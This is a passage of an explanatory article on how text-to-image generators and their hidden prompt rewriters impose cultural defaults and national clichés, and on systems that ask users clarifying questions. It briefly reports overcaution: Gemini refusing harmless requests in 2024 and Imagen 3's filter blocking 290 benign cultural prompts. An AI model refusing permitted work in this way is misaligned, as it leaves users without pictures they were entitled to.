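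| United Kingdom, English | union, jack, decker, telephone |
| United States, English | suburban |

When a prompt asked for a lawyer in Finland, GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter added snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif. For an opposition politician in Australia, DALL-E 3's rewriter added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. For a person doing sports in Egypt, it put the pyramids in the background, though the scene doesn't need them. Such additions sometimes suit the prompt. In Microsoft's example, the rewriter added the Space Needle to a request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline, where most people would expect to see it.

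The flattening ranking doesn't divide the West from everyone else, since Switzerland and Finland are both rich European countries. A high score also doesn't show that people would object. The Swiss evaluators in Kiden and colleagues' study, for example, did not find the stereotypes of their country demeaning. Rewriting may explain the lederhosen that Gemini drew for them. Gemini and Imagen 4 are both Google products, and "lederhosen" is among the ten most distinctive words that Imagen 4's rewriter added to Swiss prompts in French and Italian. However, nobody has traced the mistake to its source.

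### How far to trust the scores

The prompts without a country were all in English, so a Finnish prompt differed from its baseline in both language and place, while an American one differed only in place. This probably exaggerates the gap between Finland and the United States. Language can't explain the whole ranking, though, because Germany's prompts were in German and still came closer to the default than Australia's and India's, which were in English.

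Random variation also adds to markedness. Rewriters don't always produce the same text, so two revisions of one prompt would usually score above 0, and this may explain part of the American 0.21 to 0.31. The American and British ranges overlap, so "English-speaking" is a safer description of the default than "American".

According to Urman and colleagues, only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but the flattening score averages the two, so one can make up for the other. The Swiss and Nordic settings lead the ranking because of spread: only 15% to 22% of the added words were distinctive, while the top ten reached 77% to 96% of prompts. A geometric mean, the square root of the two shares multiplied together, would penalise this imbalance. It would give a country with 0.20 and 0.90 a score of 0.42, below a country with 0.45 on both, whereas the published formula puts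 the first country well ahead.

A high spread could also be harmless if each of the ten words appeared only where it belonged. This is unlikely for Finland, because the researchers' lists show winter imagery even in prompts about advertising, politics and family life.

### Do the added words change the pictures?

A rewriter and an image model could produce the same stereotypes independently. To isolate the rewriter's effect, the researchers gave the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's revisions of them to two open models with no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. They used only English prompts, for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. An AI model described each picture, and the researchers calculated flattening from the descriptions.

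| Flattening in the pictures | SDXL, original prompt | SDXL, revised prompt | FLUX.2, original prompt | FLUX.2, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| United Kingdom | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

An average of two shares can't exceed 1, so these figures must be on another scale. An appendix to the paper describes this version of the score as prevalence plus spread. If the figures are sums, halving them makes them comparable with the earlier scores, and the halved averages rise from 0.37 to 0.43 and from 0.42 to 0.49. On either scale, flattening increased by about 16% in both models.

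The United Kingdom accounts for about 80% of that increase in FLUX.2 and half of it in SDXL, while the figure for the United States barely changed.

Counts of individual words provide clearer evidence. The word "jack", as in Union Jack, appeared in 11.7% of descriptions of FLUX.2's pictures of British scenes with the original prompts and 39.8% with the revised ones. For SDXL, the share rose from 1.8% to 17.9%. "Desert" went from 0% to 14.3% in descriptions of FLUX.2's pictures of Australia. The same models generated the same scenes with both sets of prompts, so the revisions must have caused most of this difference.

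Markedness in the pictures also rose, but this is harder to interpret because longer prompts add details of all kinds, any of which can make two pictures less alike. In FLUX.2, the typical increase was largest for the United States, even though its flattening score hardly changed.

India is a partial exception. Both models produced details such as dhotis, bindis and curry without any rewriting, so their training must have supplied some of the stereotypes. The revisions added marigolds, rangoli (patterns made on the floor) and the Taj Mahal. After rewriting, "unpaved" fell from 6.7% to none of the descriptions of SDXL's pictures of India, and "barefoot" was no longer distinctive. Rewriting seems to have replaced some signs of poverty with signs of festivals and tourism, which may be more flattering but is still a narrow view of the country.

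### Beyond four English-speaking settings

The causal test left out the places that the rewriters flattened most, so the researchers added a case study of Switzerland. They compared pictures from prompts translated into German, French or Italian, from English prompts ending "in Switzerland", and from revisions of those English prompts. Translation alone added unrelated objects such as billboards and stovetops, while revision added lederhosen and fondue. The researchers didn't exclude pictures in which the models had misinterpreted the translated prompt, so their estimate of the effect of language may be too high. This problem doesn't affect the estimate for revision, because both sets of prompts in that comparison were in English.

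The test also depends on one rewriter, gpt-5.4-nano, which the researchers chose partly to save money. GPT-Image-1.5 lets developers choose the language model that revises prompts, and a larger one might add fewer clichés or describe them in more detail. DALL-E 3 is no longer available, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3* page, which recommends a newer generator.

In the commercial systems, the researchers could only compare words. Depending on the system, an average of 33% to 46% of the distinctive features in the pictures were already distinctive in the revised prompts. The image models may have added the rest.

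Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, also found that rewriting couldn't explain all the traditional clothing in the images. He asked DALL-E 3 for couples cooking at home and groups playing soccer in each of 208 countries. The word "traditional" appeared in 88.46% of the revised cooking prompts but only 4.33% of the soccer ones. The gap was smaller in the pictures, where 52.88% of the cooking scenes and 27.4% of the soccer scenes showed traditional clothing. At least 48 soccer pictures therefore showed traditional clothing without the word "traditional" in the revised prompt, although some of those prompts may have named a traditional garment.

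The evidence is more limited for prompts that name no culture. The causal test shows that rewriting can add national clichés when the user names a country. The markedness scores suggest that revisions without a country most closely resemble American and British ones. Neither measures how often a rewriter would turn "a breakfast plate" into bacon and eggs.

### Instructions to vary the people

When OpenAI tested an early version of DALL-E 3, the people in its pictures were mostly white, young and female. To counteract this, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's prompt rewriting to describe more diverse people whenever a prompt didn't specify their identity.

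In one strange case, the rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings and their potato subjects. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning and introduce biases of its own. It also warned that the resulting mix of people might not match the population of "any, specific culture or geographic region".

Varying the ethnicity of the people in a prompt doesn't necessarily vary the culture. In one of the revisions that Urman and colleagues published, DALL-E 3's rewriter turned "a family" into an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. They are having a picnic of sandwiches, fruit and lemonade on a checked blanket, in a park with lush lawns. The picnic could still come from an American advertisement.

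Putting variety inside each picture can also lower the match rate. Suppose four equally large groups type "a family", and everyone means a family of their own ancestry. A generator that picks one ancestry at random for each picture satisfies 25% of users. One that mixes all four in every picture satisfies nobody, though its pictures look more diverse.

The instructions didn't work consistently, either. When Baum and Villasenor entered "a group of rich people", DALL-E 3's rewritten prompt included "a diverse group", yet slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed a noticeable range of skin tones. When they entered only "rich people", the revisions they saw didn't mention diversity, and the pictures generally lacked it.

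### Gemini in February 2024

In early 2024, users showed that Google's Gemini app was drawing racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, the opposite problem from a narrow default. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google's users come from all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests.

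He accounted for the pictures and the refusals but didn't say which part of the system Google had tuned. Hidden rewriting, which OpenAI was using for the same purpose, would fit the results, but changes to the image model could have had a similar effect. According to Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses had offended users and shown bias, and promised better testing and a stricter launch process.

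### A guess made out of sight

The snow behind the Finnish lawyer makes a country look too uniform, and the racially mixed unit of German soldiers doesn't fit the place and period. The developer's system made both mistakes, which look like opposites, by applying a general assumption about what users would want to a prompt that it didn't suit. Adding more diversity instructions would not remove the snow, and removing the existing ones would bring back the narrow default. Baum and Villasenor point out that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should each reflect the people who live there, which no single rule about variety can achieve.

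Some guessing is unavoidable, but users have trouble correcting a guess they can't see. A question or an editable draft would at least make it visible. In the test with "rich people", whether the revised prompt included a request for diversity depended on the phrase "a group of". Baum and Villasenor noticed this because they could read the revisions. An ordinary user would have seen only that two similar prompts produced different crowds.

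## Naming a country or changing the language

Users who can't see the rewritten prompt can still write a longer one themselves. Someone who gets bacon and eggs can ask for a Japanese breakfast, name the dish or type the request in Japanese. These cues often bring the picture closer to what the user meant, but the new picture can also be wrong in a different way.

### What a country name adds

In Basu and colleagues' 27-country survey, naming the participant's country in the prompt raised the average rating for resemblance to local surroundings from 2.39 to 3.49 out of 5. The gain was 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion.

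| Average rating, both generators | No country named | Country named | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 | 1.17 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 | 1.24 |
| New Zealand | 2.23 | 3.10 | 0.87 |
| Chile | 2.15 | 3.12 | 0.97 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| All 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

Scores rose in every country, and the gap between the highest and lowest fell from 1.41 points to 0.73. Americans gained least, because the default already suited them. In six countries, including Chile, New Zealand and South Africa, pictures made with the country's name still scored lower than the pictures Americans got without naming theirs.

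Some of the gain may come from the word "typical" rather than the country name, since the longer prompts asked for things like "a typical house in Japan" and the plain ones only for "a house". Flags also inflate the gain, because a generator can hardly get a flag right unless the prompt names the country. If the average rating for flags rose from 1 to 5, that alone would add 0.4 points to the average across the ten nouns, more than a third of the total gain.

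### What people expect beyond the words

Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CULTURALFRAMES*, studied what still goes wrong in newer generators when the prompt already contains a cultural cue. They took short statements of social norms from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource based on interviews with communities. One is that Indians greet the eldest person first, and that some touch an elder's feet as a sign of respect. They then used GPT-4o to turn these statements into everyday scenes, such as "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple".

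Two language models then removed prompts that were too abstract, didn't fit the culture or couldn't be drawn. Three people who knew the culture voted on each of the remaining prompts. This left 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates, with 90 to 110 for each of ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa.

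OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev each generated one picture per prompt. Three raters from the relevant country judged each of the 3,637 pictures. All the raters were nationals who had been born and spent most of their childhood in that country, and all except some of the Chinese raters still lived there.

Raters scored each picture 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched the prompt. If they gave less than 1, they said whether the problem was with something stated in the prompt or something unstated that the culture implied. For example, the prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding" mentions the couple but not the sacred fire or the priest, which people who know Hindu weddings expect to see.

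Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. The table converts the published breakdown of these ratings into shares of all ratings.

| Rater's judgement | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|
| Full match | 56% |
| Problem with a stated detail only | 22% |
| Problem with an unstated detail only | 14% |
| Problems with both | 8% |

Nayak and colleagues report that 68% of the ratings below full marks involved unmet stated expectations and 49% involved unmet unstated ones, with some involving both. These come to about 30% and 22% of all ratings. The 44% of ratings that fell below full marks also include partial matches, such as a wedding that is right except for the missing priest.

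GPT-Image matched prompts best, with an average score of 0.85, followed by Imagen 3 at 0.79, Stable Diffusion at 0.66 and FLUX at 0.63. About half of GPT-Image's problems involved details stated in the prompt and half involved unstated ones, while stated details caused most of the problems in the two open models. As generators get better at following instructions, a larger share of the remaining complaints may concern things the user never wrote.

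The balance also differed by country. About two-thirds of comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned stated details, compared with about a third from Japan and Iran. Nayak and colleagues conclude that generators miss more unstated expectations in Asia and the Middle East. The shares alone can't establish this, because the share of complaints about unstated details also rises when a generator makes fewer mistakes with stated ones.

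### Can software replace the raters?

The researchers compared the raters' scores with those from several automatic measures, using a rank correlation on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The best automatic measure of how well a picture matched its prompt had a correlation of 0.31 with the raters' scores. Human raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.38 with each other, so part of the low score reflects disagreement among people.

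The software did worse at explaining what was wrong. One of the best measures, VIEScore, uses GPT-4o to give both a score and a reason. When other language models compared its reasons with the raters' comments, they rated the overlap 2.19 out of 5 on average. A developer could use such scores to rank pictures roughly without learning that the wedding pictures lacked a fire. Another measure, TIFA, checks only details stated in the prompt, so it can't detect the missing fire.

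These weaknesses also affect the team's test of a remedy. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash add objects, family roles, settings and mood to the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country. With the longer prompts, the VIEScore for FLUX's pictures rose from 7.3 to 8.4. The extra detail probably helped, but no human raters checked the new pictures. Because the researchers chose prompts that had scored badly, generating new pictures from the original prompts might also have raised the score.

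### The dish, the category and the country

*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of detail that users can add to a prompt, using 300 dishes, garments, buildings, festivals, artworks and people from 64 countries. Its four main prompts gave the item's name alone, the name and its category, the name and its country, or all three. For jiaozi, the category is "dumpling" and the country is China.

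Adding a country name may not help if the generator doesn't recognise the dish. For banku, which the collection lists as a dumpling from Ghana, the name alone produced a picture of a bank, and adding "from Ghana" produced a man. Adding the category as well produced dumplings, though Ghanaian viewers thought they looked generic. A generator also drew pabellón criollo, a Venezuelan dish, as a building. One Venezuelan rater gave that picture the lowest score for cultural fit, while another gave it the highest and suggested that the prompt should have said it was food.

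Rege and colleagues studied the effect across the whole collection by using software to score how similar each item's pictures were to the generator's pictures of its category, such as "a dumpling". Pictures of pierogi, the Polish dumplings, scored 0.83, and pictures of banku scored 0.49. Adding the category to the prompt raised similarity by an average of 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the generator and the software.

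For the two newer generators that people rated, the items whose pictures moved most towards the category tended to be those whose name-only pictures looked least like real photographs (correlations of −0.31 to −0.37). A large change suggests that the generator hadn't recognised the name. The new picture may still be wrong, because banku that looks more like an ordinary dumpling may not look like banku. The published human ratings don't compare the four wordings, so they can't show how much each added detail helps a user.

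Adding detail to a prompt also can't make up for what the generator hasn't learned in training. The more often a dish's name appeared in the training captions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the more confident raters were that the generated picture showed that dish (a correlation of 0.59). A user can specify that banku is a dumpling, but if the training data included too few pictures of banku, the user may also have to describe its shape, colour and texture.

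### Writing in another language

People who write in their own language supply a cultural cue without adding any words. In *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues tested how much this cue affects the picture. They used 200 concepts, such as "food" and "wedding", in ten languages, and six older generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL-E 2. They translated some prompts fully and translated only the concept in others, leaving the rest of the prompt in English. Other prompts stayed in English but named a nationality ("a photo of Russian food") or ended in meaningless letters from another alphabet.

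An AI model then named the country each picture seemed to come from. Translating the word was often enough to give the picture recognisable national features, but the effect depended on the generator's text encoder. Stable Diffusion's encoder had picked up other languages incidentally from its training data. AltDiffusion's encoder had learned to represent translations of the same word in similar ways, and its pictures carried fewer national features when only the language changed.

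This makes sense, because an encoder that encodes the Japanese word for breakfast exactly like the English one passes on nothing that indicates Japan. When the software attributed AltDiffusion's pictures for translated concepts to the wrong culture, that culture was always American or German. Naming the nationality in English made up for much of the lost cue.

When the researchers added a single Arabic, Russian or German letter to "a photo of a king", Stable Diffusion drew kings with features of the corresponding culture. Part of the effect of language therefore comes from the script rather than the meaning of the words. Both script and language are imprecise cues, since Arabic letters are used in both Morocco and Iraq, and a prompt in Spanish could come from Spain or Mexico.

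Changing the language of a prompt can also make generators less likely to draw what the user asked for. Ventura and colleagues found that the more non-English text a prompt contained, the less reliably the generators drew the requested concept. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, found that this problem persists in the open model HiDream-O1. Given a prompt about a married couple's leisure time, the model drew a couple at leisure when the prompt was in English or Chinese, but not when it was in Thai or Hindi.

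### Do the cues change how people behave in the picture?

Culture includes values as well as food and clothing, so Lyu and colleagues examined the values that pictures convey. They used six scales from Geert Hofstede, who compared national cultures through surveys. One scale, power distance, measures how far people accept unequal authority. Another runs from individualism to obligation towards a group.

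The researchers wrote scenarios that left these values open, such as "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom". A generator could draw the teacher lecturing while students raise their hands, or leaning in to listen to one of them. Six current systems, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, drew 960 scenarios. The researchers varied the language of the prompt and whether it ended with a sentence such as "Set the scene in China."

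Three AI models looked for evidence of each value in the pictures and voted. For each scale, the score is

S = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of pictures that support only one end of the scale, b the number that support only the other, and c the number that support both. Suppose that 10 of 100 pictures show only acceptance of hierarchy, 70 show only equality and 20 show both. The score for power distance is then −0.60. If naming a country changed these counts to 25, 54 and 21, the score would rise to −0.29.

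With six systems and six scales, each comparison produces 36 pairs of scores. The table shows the typical change, how often the score stayed on the same side of zero, and how many changes were too large to put down to chance.

| Change to the prompt | Median change in score | Same direction (of 36) | Clear changes (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, no country named | 0.07 | 36 | 0 |
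| No country to United States, in English | 0.05 | 35 | 0 |
| No country to China, in English | 0.14 | 32 | 7 |
| United States to China, in English | 0.08 | 32 | 9 |

Country names had more effect than language, but mostly on two scales. Replacing the United States with China in English prompts raised power distance by an average of 0.31 and lowered individualism by 0.22. Switching from English to Chinese changed no scale by more than 0.09 on average. But across all six scales, the median change was almost the same whether the country or the language changed. Naming the United States had less effect than naming China, which fits the earlier evidence that default pictures resemble American ones.

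The pictures mostly kept the same overall leanings with or without a cue. They tended to show people as equals, making their own choices and enjoying themselves. The AI judges may have missed some subtler signs of change. On 60 pictures that people also reviewed, the judges found only 187 of the 286 value leanings the reviewers identified, though the judges rarely reported one the reviewers rejected.

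### National scores as a yardstick

Lyu and colleagues compare the pictures with published national scores from 0 to 100. China scores 80 for power distance and 24 for indulgence, while the United States scores 40 and 68. They argue that when pictures lean the same way for both countries, users have little control over the values shown.

The two kinds of score measure different things. A national score summarises survey answers, so China's score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of Chinese classrooms or family dinners look hierarchical. The middle of the survey scale also doesn't necessarily correspond to zero on the picture scale. A picture of a Chinese family agreeing on house rules together may therefore be realistic. Most of the generator's Chinese scenes still lean towards equality, but that doesn't show that the generator is wrong.

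Taken at face value, the national scores don't suggest that the default pictures are American either. The United States scores 62 on the scale from care to achievement, which is towards the achievement end, but the pictures lean towards care. They also lean strongly towards long-term thinking, on which the United States scores 50 and China 77.

A more reasonable use of the scores is to check whether naming a country moves the pictures in the expected direction, as the researchers also do. But such a shift can be a stereotype. For a scene with a guest and a higher-status host, Nano Banana 2 drew a face-to-face conversation when the prompt named the United States or no country. When the prompt named China, the guest bowed slightly and offered something with both hands to an older man in a Zhongshan suit, the buttoned jacket associated with Mao. The researchers count this as a shift towards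 Chinese values, but a user in Shanghai who wanted an ordinary office visit might call it a cliché.

A national average is also weak evidence about the person typing. Lyu and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank cultures or infer anyone's values. They suggest having people from the communities concerned check whether a bow or a seating plan really has the meaning assigned to it in the scale.

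### Someone else's default or a stereotype of one's own

When a prompt has no cultural cue, image generators tend to fill in the defaults of a culture other than the user's, but adding a cue often produces a cliché. A well-known early example is *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes* (2023), in which the news site Rest of World analysed 3,000 Midjourney pictures of a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food from each of six countries. The Indonesian food almost always came on banana leaves. Midjourney has changed a great deal since then, so the results are dated, but they show the problem clearly.

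Indonesians serve food on banana leaves, so no single picture was necessarily wrong. But suppose 70% of the people who ask for "an Indonesian plate of food" expect an ordinary ceramic plate. A generator that always draws a banana leaf will match what at most 30% of them expect, even if the food is perfect. Naming the country corrected the food but introduced a mismatch in how it is served.

Captions may explain part of this. People seldom name the country when they describe their own kitchen, so pictures labelled "Indonesian" probably overrepresent things that photographers thought were notably Indonesian. Tourists also take many of the pictures. Rege and colleagues cite an estimate that they took about 47% of the photographs from underrepresented countries in one large collection.

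Estimates of how often a cue produces a stereotype vary widely. Raters in Nayak and colleagues' study flagged 10% to 16% of each generator's pictures, compared with nearly 75% in Kiden and colleagues' eight-country evaluation. The studies used different prompts and generators, but the number of pictures each rater sees also matters. Nayak and colleagues showed raters one picture per prompt from each generator, and they point out that this makes repeated patterns hard to notice. For example, a banana leaf looks like a reasonable choice in a single picture, and raters would be more likely to see it as a stereotype if it appeared in a hundred pictures in a row.

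A cue can also have too little effect. Nationality words such as "Iranian" and "Brazilian" were among the words raters most often marked as badly depicted, either because the picture lacked something specific to the country or because the raters couldn't relate to the scene. Raters in Europe and South America struggled to find anything in the pictures that pointed to their country. When software sorted Imagen 3's pictures by similarity, those of Asian countries formed distinct groups, but those of other countries did not.

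An image with national scenery can pass a check for cultural fit even when it leaves out what the prompt asked for. One of Rege and colleagues' prompts named the Hardangerbunad, a traditional Norwegian costume, and the generator drew mountains and fjords. A Norwegian rater gave the picture full marks for cultural fit but noted that it showed no costume.

### Who has to keep trying

Users can often correct a cliché by adding more detail, such as "Indonesian home cooking on a white plate". But each correction takes time, and the user has to work out what the generator got wrong. Someone who asks for banku and gets a picture of a bank has to guess that the generator doesn't recognize the word, then think of an English category for the dish. A Thai speaker may have to switch to English to get the right subject, then name Thailand to replace the cultural cue that a Thai prompt might have given.

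Some of this effort is wasted because image generators can rewrite or block prompts. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, one prompt described a person who had chosen between a family celebration and an enjoyable personal plan. HiDream's prompt rewriter dropped the celebration and described someone with outstretched arms on a mountain summit. Imagen 3's safety filter blocked 290 of Nayak and colleagues' 983 prompts, mostly because of rules against showing children. A user may therefore be unable to get a picture of grandchildren greeting their grandfather, however carefully they describe it.

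This extra work is a quality-of-service harm when it falls mainly on certain groups, as it did with the north-east Indian breakfast in Kiden and colleagues' workshops. The ratings from 27 countries also suggest that the work falls unevenly. Japanese participants rated pictures from prompts that named Japan only slightly higher than Americans rated pictures from prompts that named no country.

Counting attempts would understate the gap, because some people give up. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 40% of the time for one group and 10% for another, and that everyone stops after four attempts. (These numbers are invented.)

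| | 40% chance per attempt | 10% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts made | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Users who get the right picture | 87% | 34% |
| Average attempts if nobody gave up | 2.5 | 10 |

About two-thirds of the second group left without the picture they wanted. A company would miss this if it looked only at the number of attempts, which differed modestly between the groups (2.2 against 3.4).

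Researchers have measured very little of this effort. In all five studies that tested country names, added details or languages, the researchers supplied the prompts, and people or software judged the results. None had users from different countries start with their own picture in mind and rewrite the prompt until they got it or gave up. Such a study would need to record the number of attempts, the words added and the time spent, and include the people who gave up.

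## Asking the user before drawing

A system that asks a clarifying question before it draws saves the user some of the work of correcting a wrong picture, because it identifies the missing detail and the user only has to answer. But the question interrupts everyone, including people who would have been happy with the default output.

### What a question is worth

In decision theory, a piece of information is worth as much as it improves the best available decision. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, apply this idea to an assistant that can question the user before an image generator draws. In simplified form,

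value of a question = E_o[max_y E(U(y) | o)] − max_y E(U(y))

U(y) is the value of picture y to the user, o is the user's answer, and E is an average over whatever is unknown. The first term is the highest expected value the system can achieve by drawing after the user answers, and the second is the highest it can achieve without asking.

Suppose that, for the four invented breakfast groups, a matching picture scores 1, any other picture scores 0, and 0.1 is subtracted if the user has to answer a question. Without a question, the system does best by drawing eggs, which scores 0.40 on average. A question that lists all four breakfasts lets it draw the right one every time, so asking raises the average score by 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, or by 0.50 after subtracting 0.1 for answering. The table compares this question with some worse ones.

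| What the system does (invented example) | Eggs group | Rice group | Flatbread group | Idli group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws eggs without asking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Offers all four breakfasts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Offers only eggs, pancakes or cereal | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.30 |
| Offers the same three and an "other" box that costs 0.3 to use | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.78 |
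| Asks "Eggs?", then "Rice?", then "Flatbread?" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

Offering all four breakfasts lowers the eggs group's score by 0.1 and raises everyone else's from 0 to 0.9. Offering only eggs, pancakes or cereal is worse than not asking, because everyone takes the penalty for being asked and the only people who get the right breakfast would have got it anyway. A question can be based on the same narrow assumption as a default picture, and the assumption may be harder to spot because the user seems to have had a choice.

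An "other" box fixes most of the problem, but the users who have to type in it are the same ones who had to write longer prompts before. Asking yes-or-no questions about the most popular options first has a similar effect, since a user who wants idli has to say no three times.

Asking doesn't always raise the average score. If 95% of users meant eggs, drawing eggs at once would score 0.95 and asking would score 0.90. With this penalty for asking, the question lowers the average whenever more than 90% of users mean the same breakfast, although it would still help the other users a great deal.

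The table's values also depend on the generator being able to draw whatever the user picks. At DALL-E 3's 16% success rate for named Nigerian dishes, a user who answered the question would get 0.16 − 0.1 = 0.06, barely better than getting eggs. *Culture-TRIP* (2025) describes a system that could help. It looks up a cultural term in sources such as Wikipedia, and a language model adds background and visual details to the prompt, scores the result and revises it. The system might give the generator a description of adalu, but it can't discover that the user wanted adalu, because it needs a term to look up.

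### Questions or scenes to choose from

*Resolving Ambiguities in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) presents TIED, short for Text-to-ImagE Disambiguation, an early system from researchers at Amazon. They placed a language model between the user and the generator and tried two ways of getting the missing detail. Given "The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is green", the language model could ask "Is the bird green?" or describe the possible scenes in words and let the user choose one. The system then added the answer to the end of the original prompt.

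The test used 1,200 prompts with 4,690 possible readings. The person playing the user had to aim for one of these readings and left questions unanswered if they didn't help. Clarification improved the match with the intended reading by more than 11% on average, across more than 15,000 images from two generators of the time, OpenAI's DALL-E and DALL-E Mega. It made some pictures worse, mainly for prompts such as "The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate", because the generators handled prepositions badly.

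Many of the prompts were ambiguous in the strict sense, but 355 were underspecified. "An image of a florist", for example, leaves the person's identity open. When the prompt specified that the florist was male, female, an old man or dark-skinned, the generators produced a more varied set of florists. The paper supports this mostly with example pictures, which show that a generator can follow an answer about identity but give less evidence of whether a system will ask for one.

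The language models learned what to ask from six examples in their instructions. The only example about a person was "Is the violinist a female?", which may explain why "An image of a programmer" led to a question about gender. Other prompts led to useless questions, such as "is the dancer dancing?" and "is the cook in the kitchen?" These models date from 2019 to 2022, and current ones would probably do much better. But if a developer's examples all concern gender, the system could still end up never asking about food.

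For identity, the prompts cover only gender, age and skin colour. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Is the Elephant Flying?*, an earlier version of the paper, that no list could cover every reading of such a prompt. They also explain that they didn't let the system choose a reading by common sense because several may be equally sensible, and a user may want the unusual one. Both points apply to breakfast, since eggs are the sensible reading to some people and idli to others.

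### A graph of what the system doesn't know

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses "A breakfast plate" as its example of a prompt that people from different cultures picture differently. The paper's prototypes, built at Google DeepMind, turn a prompt into a belief graph, which records what might be in the picture and the system's estimate of how likely each possibility is.

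For a prompt about a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph contains the breakfast and the table, along with implied items such as a fork (35% likely) and background features such as the time of day. Each item has attributes, and each attribute has a list of possible values. In the published example, the system gives American cuisine a probability of 9% and lists Indian and Faroese food among the alternatives. Users can open and edit the graph, so they can see the system's assumptions before it draws the picture.

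One of the three prototypes uses a formula to decide what to ask. For each attribute, it calculates

score = I(item) × I(attribute) × P(item) × H(attribute)

The system scores each possible question by multiplying the importance of the item, the importance of the attribute, the probability that the item appears at all, and the entropy of the attribute's possible values, which measures how uncertain the system is about them. Importance runs from 0 to 1. The system asks the question with the highest score. Suppose that a breakfast and a table are both certain to appear. Breakfast has an importance of 1 and its cuisine 0.9, and the system assigns four cuisines probabilities of 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent. The entropy is 1.9 bits, so the score is about 1.7. If the table has an importance of 0.4 and its wood 0.3, with four equally likely kinds of wood, the score for wood is 0.24. The system therefore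 asks about the cuisine, as most users would want.

Now suppose that the language model is 99% sure that breakfast means eggs. The entropy drops to about 0.1 bits and the score to 0.09, so the system asks about the wood instead. A narrow assumption can therefore remove the useful question altogether. (Apart from the breakfast shares, these inputs are also invented, but the effect follows from the formula.)

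Another weakness is that Hahn and colleagues' system uses one set of importance scores for everyone, even though they note that people disagree about what matters in a picture. The food scores higher than the kind of wood, but Pranav M R and colleagues give an example where the wood matters more, a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue.

The formula-based prototype suggests the answers it rates most probable. In the paper's example, it asks which cuisine to show and suggests American, Indian, European and Chinese. Users can type a different answer, which a Nigerian user would have to do to get Nigerian food.

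In the other two prototypes, a language model writes the question. One gives the model the belief graph, while the other gives it only the conversation and a set of written principles, such as asking about what is still uncertain and keeping questions easy to answer. To compare the three, a language model played a user who had a target picture in mind and answered 15 questions about it. An AI model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the final image matched a detailed description of the target.

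| Set of target pictures | No questions | Formula picks the question | Language model with belief graph | Language model with principles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| ImageInWords (varied, with long descriptions) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DesignBench (30 artistic scenes) | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Asking questions helped on every set. The best prototype, which had no belief graph, scored between 1.8 and 2.7 times as high as drawing straight away. Hahn and colleagues found that the version with the graph relied too heavily on importance scores, which were sometimes wrong. The graph may be more useful for users to read and edit than for choosing questions.

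Raters also ranked the pictures by how close they were to the target. Hahn and colleagues report that a picture from one of the prototypes came first in more than 80% of cases. But chance alone would give 75%, because three of the four pictures in each comparison came from the prototypes. The picture made without questions would come first 25% of the time by chance. It came first 13% to 22% of the time for content, depending on the set, and 3% to 16% of the time for style, so the prototypes' advantage was clearer for style.

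### Training an assistant on hidden details

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a language model to ask the user questions, rather than giving it instructions on how to ask them. Their method needs only detailed descriptions of photographs, not recorded conversations with people.

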